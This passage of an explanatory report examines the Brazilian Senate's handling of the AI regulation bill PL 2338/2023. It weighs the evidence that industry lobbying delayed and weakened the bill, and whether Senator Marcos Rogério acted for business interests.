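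Marcos Rogério's influence is clearest in amendment 157 and in the parts of amendment 153 on information integrity, which Gomes credited to him alone. He filed both on 2 December, three days before the vote. Drafting them did not require five months, and he had already set out the concern behind them on 9 July. The delay may have made the rapporteur more willing to accept them, after talks that nobody recorded.

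### The full Senate and the Chamber of Deputies

The government had hoped the full Senate would finish voting on the bill that same Thursday. Senators approved the urgency request but asked for more time to study the committee's text, so the vote moved to the following week, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024).

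By then senators had filed 45 more amendments, none under Marcos Rogério's name. Senator Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of his own, and on 10 December Gomes recommended rejecting the rest. The parties also withdrew every request for a separate vote on a particular point, so the dispute over information integrity that Randolfe and Marcos Rogério had both predicted never came to a vote. The Senate approved the committee's text with one wording change, in article 44. The log lists four senators as opposed: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that a group of well-known artists followed the vote.

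The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, where it slowed down again. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote, saying that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). On 25 August, during the election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur. It is unclear whether the Chamber made any progress between then and December 2026. If the deputies change the text, it will have to go back to the Senate.

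## The charge that the delays served lobbying, from 2024 to today

Critics blamed business lobbying for the stalled vote before the committee approved the bill. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, researchers who belong to the communication-rights group Diracom, made the charge most plainly in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato around 28 November 2024. They wrote that the committee had tried to vote on Gomes's report and failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, along with resistance from the right and far right. They did not name Marcos Rogério or explain how the lobbying had stopped the vote. A few days later, a news report in Brasil de Fato also described resistance from the CNI, Google and Meta, but attributed the July postponement to Viana's decision.

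Valente and Martins blamed the federal government as well as companies and the opposition. They said the government had quietly supported the bill but had begun pushing for a weaker text in the last few days, after its economic and industry ministries joined the talks. They suspected that business groups were guiding those ministries.

On 3 December, the day the committee put off its vote for another 48 hours, the digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil published *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The organisation backed Gomes's November text despite its losses for workers. It found it extremely worrying that powerful industries, both traditional industry and the big technology companies, were trying to dilute the text by deleting the copyright chapter, freeing more stages of development from impact assessment, and dropping the rule on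 algorithms that manage people's attention online. The statement contains no accusation that anyone delayed the vote.

Data Privacy Brasil belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which had published its own warning on 29 November about setbacks in the bill. André Fernandes, another member of the coalition, told Brasil de Fato that much had moved out of the high-risk category and that many rules had become only good practice. These groups had reason to want a prompt vote, because they saw the text getting weaker.

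### What industry wanted and what it got

The CNI and technology companies wanted the law to regulate how people use AI, not how developers build it, and to let authorities act only on risks listed in the law. The news site Núcleo summarized their position this way in an investigation that the Pulitzer Center published in English as *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024). The industry ministry similarly argued that Brazil needed more legal certainty to attract investment in AI.

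Izalci had presented the business case to the committee on 9 July, holding the CNI's report. According to Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he objected that the bill's first article regulated the technology itself, unlike the laws of several other countries. He later said that other groups shared the CNI's concerns, including Brasscom, an association of technology companies.

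Viana replied that one confederation had raised ten points and nine had been met, but the tenth had become controversial. He declined to name the confederation, though Izalci had just cited the CNI. Gomes complained in the same meeting that an institution could not negotiate ten points, win nine and then attack all of the committee's work over the last one. Neither man listed the points, so the count is hard to check. If it was roughly right, industry had won most of what it asked for before the long postponement began.

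Gomes also sympathized with part of the CNI's case. On 4 July he had singled out its argument about development and said that Brazil had no policy to support its factories and was therefore turning them into assemblers of foreign parts (Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024)).

The dispute over copyright came later. Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), a statement on behalf of several industries, urged the committee's senators to consider how the copyright rules would affect AI's potential in health, education, farming and manufacturing. The Pulitzer Center investigation was probably quoting this statement when it reported business associations' warning that the requirements "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible". The statement is timed at 17.00 on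 3 December, about an hour after the Senate's agenda marked that day's vote as postponed. It therefore cannot have caused the 48-hour delay, though its signatories were using the extra time.

The platforms cared most about the high-risk label for their recommendation systems. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* described intense lobbying by big technology companies against that label. The table lists the main demands that critics and journalists attributed to industry and what Gomes did about each.

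| Demand | Gomes's response |
|---|---|
| Take content-recommendation systems off the high-risk list | Narrowed the entry on 4 July and deleted it on 5 December |
| Exempt research and testing before a system reaches the market | Agreed on 28 November, except for tests in real conditions |
| Remove protections for workers | Cut most of them on 28 November |
| Limit the high-risk list to systems named in the law | Refused, but on 5 December made regulators give fuller reasons for additions |
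| Delete the copyright chapter | Refused, but adjusted the wording on 5 December |

According to Valente and Martins, the workers' protections that were cut included measures against mass dismissals and a guarantee that a person would review automated decisions affecting workers. The CNI had opposed the protections.

Gomes defended the open-ended list partly on business grounds. He said on 5 December that if the law covered only the uses it named, companies with equally risky but unlisted systems would gain an unfair advantage, which could hurt Brazilian industry. He also rejected an amendment to give employers' confederations seats in the system that would supervise AI.

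That day he thanked the CNI, which he said had indicated that it agreed with the text and its recommendations. The same list of supporters included the banking federation, São Paulo's industry federation and Coalizão Direitos na Rede (Senado Federal). Industry had gained a lot, but the digital-rights groups still thought the bill was worth passing.

### Who wrote the amendments

According to Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Laércio Oliveira told the committee that people who knew the subject better than he did would bring him ideas, and he would turn them into amendments to help the rapporteur. Many people had come to his office to talk about AI in the previous ten days. This is all legal. Brazil has no law regulating lobbying, so companies do not have to disclose whom they meet or what they ask for.

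People who worked in the Senate or followed the committee told Núcleo's reporters it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators, but the article does not name these people or identify any such amendment. The reporters also asked for the names of visitors to the Senate on 3–5 December, during the final week. The Senate's security department refused, saying the names were personal data, although the Chamber of Deputies answers similar requests.

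The Pulitzer Center article identifies Marcos Rogério as the author of the amendment that took recommendation systems off the high-risk list, and notes that YouTube, X, TikTok and Meta use such systems. It does not claim that a company wrote the amendment for him. It also does not mention that Mecias de Jesus and Izalci had asked for the same change.

The most specific evidence of shared drafting concerns two senators whom nobody has named and who may not include Rogério. *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, by the journalist Laís Martins (2025), reports that a Brazilian delegation that included senators met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Washington in March 2024. Two senators from the delegation then filed dozens of amendments that would have weakened the bill, some in identical language. The two may have copied each other or used the same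 adviser, but a common outside source is at least as likely.

Marcos Rogério was probably not one of the two. On 5 December Senator Chico Rodrigues recalled going with Marcos Pontes, Sergio Moro, Esperidião Amin and Jorge Seif to Pittsburgh and Washington to discuss AI, and did not mention Marcos Rogério. This seems to be the same trip, since Laís Martins wrote that Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, took part. But Rodrigues gave no date and may not have listed everyone.

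Even so, some of Marcos Rogério's amendments closely matched other senators' aims. Gomes grouped Marcos Rogério's proposals to ease impact assessments with those of Pontes, Oliveira, Izalci, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus. The six senators may well have heard the idea from the same people. But a shared aim is weaker evidence of a common source than identical wording, and none of these investigations compares the wording of his amendments with anyone else's.

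Two later investigations give a better idea of the scale of lobbying in Brazil, though neither covers the Senate committee's work in detail or mentions Marcos Rogério. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025), which is mostly about an earlier bill on fake news, identified 75 government-relations staff at 15 technology companies, including 19 at Meta. The researchers started from some LinkedIn profiles and found others through the site's recommendations. Two-thirds of the staff had previously worked in government. The count leaves out trade associations, a serious gap because they, along with law firms and lobbying groups, did much of the lobbying on the AI bill.

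Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* counted at least 83 visits by lobbyists for large AI companies in the Chamber's entry records between May and October 2025, after the bill had left the Senate. It found that 15 members of the Chamber's AI committee had received the lobbyists in their offices, and it compared the visits with what deputies said in public. The comparison shows access and agreement more clearly than influence. Deputy Vitor Lippi, for example, had argued for a lenient law on the day he met OpenAI's policy chief for Latin America, but he said that the meeting took place after the hearing and that he had held his views for years.

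### Did industry want the delay?

Some of the delay probably served lobbying, judging by Izalci's use of the CNI's report, Viana's suspicions in June and Gomes's later remark that every sector had pleaded for more time.

Although the CNI and technology companies wanted a weaker bill, none of the accounts from 2024 quotes them asking the committee to postpone. Technology companies had campaigned publicly to stop a vote on the fake news bill, but Laís Martins noted that they kept a lower profile on the AI bill and relied on sympathetic senators and experts. Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil and no ally of the companies, attributed part of the delay to the government. He told Núcleo that talks with companies had dragged on because the government insisted on keeping information integrity in the bill.

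### Did industry gain from it?

The best-supported part of the charge is that the bill became weaker during the delays. The text due for a vote on 9 July still had the mandatory preliminary assessment, the narrowed high-risk entry for recommendation systems and, apparently, the fuller protections for workers. By 5 December, all of these were gone or much weaker.

It is harder to say how much of this the delay caused. The full Senate or the Chamber could have made the same changes after a July vote. The government's change of position may also have mattered more than the delay, although the industry ministry told Núcleo that the CNI's proposals "were not fully accepted" and that it had only tried to improve the bill. Industry was also not the only beneficiary, since by December Gomes had added an explicit ban on AI systems intended to help produce child sexual abuse material.

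### Was Marcos Rogério acting for industry?

Rogério told the committee in July and December, and Brasil de Fato after the vote, that he was cautious because of freedom of expression. His *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* (2024), the original version of amendment 157, relies entirely on the same argument. It would have required a separate law for any rules on online content that could affect free expression, including rules on AI used to moderate or recommend posts. He based the amendment on an international treaty on civil and political rights, and cited a test under which a limit on speech must be set out clearly in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

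This is a serious legal argument. Accepting it would also have benefited the platforms by keeping their moderation and recommendation systems out of regulators' reach until Congress passed another law. That benefit does not show that the platforms were behind the proposal, since an opposition senator worried about government control of speech had his own reasons to make it.

Freedom of expression does not explain all of his amendments, however, and he probably did carry some business demands into the bill. Several amendments, such as those on governance and impact assessments, would have reduced companies' costs. In June, after calling the sectors' demands legitimate, he mentioned the demands every senator's office was receiving and, in the next sentence, the series of amendments he had submitted.

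There is little evidence that Marcos Rogério sought the delay on behalf of business. On 9 July he left it to Izalci to make the business case for waiting. Pontes's argument for new hearings on the new text did not depend on what any company wanted either. No investigation has found a message, a meeting record or a witness connecting Marcos Rogério's requests for postponement to a company or association.

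Marcos Rogério does not seem to have answered the lobbying charge directly, perhaps because most of those who made it did not name him. He came closest on 5 December, when he said that the interests of a branch of government, an ideology or a technology must not capture the debate on free speech and social media. In the same speech he said that friends and interest groups had appealed to him about copyright. He spoke of these appeals as openly as he had of the sectors' visits in June, and evidently saw them as a normal part of a senator's work.
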